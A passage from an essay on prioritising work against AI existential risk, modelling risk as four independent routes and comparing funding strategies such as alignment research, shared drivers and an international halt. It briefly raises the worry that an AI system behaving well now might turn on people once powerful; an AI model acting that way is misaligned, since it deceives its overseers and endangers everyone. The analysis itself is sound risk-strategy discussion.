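In the running example, closing the misalignment route lowers the total risk from 34.4% to 27.1% if nothing else changes. If closing it also makes AI so much more powerful and widespread that the risk from each of the other three routes rises from 10% to 15%, the total rises to 1 − 0.85³, or 38.6%. The total is unchanged if each of those three risks rises to about 13%, or to just under 12% if alignment work only halves the risk from misalignment.

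*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues the opposite, that alignment research is unlikely to backfire. Aligned AI could also help close other routes, for example by finding flaws in software before criminals do or by designing vaccines. If it lowered the risk from each of the other three routes to 7%, the total risk would fall to 19.6%. Nielsen also wants AI to help with defence and mentions a proposal for wearable devices that would detect environmental threats and adjust the immune system in response. The disagreement is about whether such defences would arrive before the weapons.

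Nielsen's practical advice also depends on the claim that companies will pay for alignment anyway because it serves their business. If so, an additional person would usually do more good working on governance, a slowdown, or defences outside the AI companies. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, aligning it has to be the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal and probably well supplied.

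This answer is more convincing for some alignment work than for the rest. Companies lose customers when a chatbot is rude, so they have a strong reason to prevent rudeness. They have less commercial reason to check whether a system that behaves perfectly now would turn on people once it was powerful enough. The market may therefore produce too little of the research that matters most for blocking the misalignment route.

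### Four ways to use the next grant

A funder who can afford only one project does best to work on the largest route, if the same money would reduce any route by a similar proportion. With the four large risks, halving the risk from misalignment lowers the total risk by 6.3 points, compared with 1.8 points for halving the risk from gradual erosion.

A neglected route is a better place to spend money if it still has cheap improvements and the others don't. If many people already work on misalignment, another grant might cut that risk by only a tenth, from 60% to 54%, which lowers the overall risk by 1.3 points. Halving the risk from gradual erosion for the same money would then be better. But people may have neglected a route because nobody knows how to block it, and then the money would achieve little.

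Work on a shared driver, such as race pressure or weak institutions, can reduce the risk from every route a little. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of dividing existential risk into nearly independent "cause areas", which makes this option easy to overlook. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that making groups better at thinking together would increase resilience against many dangers. If four routes each carry a 10% risk, reducing each risk by about 24% lowers the overall risk as much as closing one route completely. If each carries a 60% risk, a reduction of about 17% is enough. This strategy is therefore best when the driver affects most of the routes and closing even one completely would be very difficult.

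Working on general human failings doesn't remove the need to work on specific AI doomsday scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the argument that human failings cause AI risk, so people should work on those failings instead. They reply that some scenarios may not require human failings, that preventing the relevant failings may itself require studying the scenarios, and that people can do both.

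Pursuing a common-mode defeater, such as a strict international halt, makes most sense for people who think catastrophe is nearly certain. A complete defeater would remove all of the risk. If the total risk is 97.4%, a project that makes such a defeater 4 percentage points more likely reduces risk as much as closing one of the four routes. If the total is 34.4%, the project has to make the defeater 21 points more likely. If the defeater would remove only half the risk, both increases would have to be twice as large. The choice also depends on what a failed attempt would do. An unsuccessful campaign for a halt might still slow the race, but it might also persuade governments to develop AI in secret.
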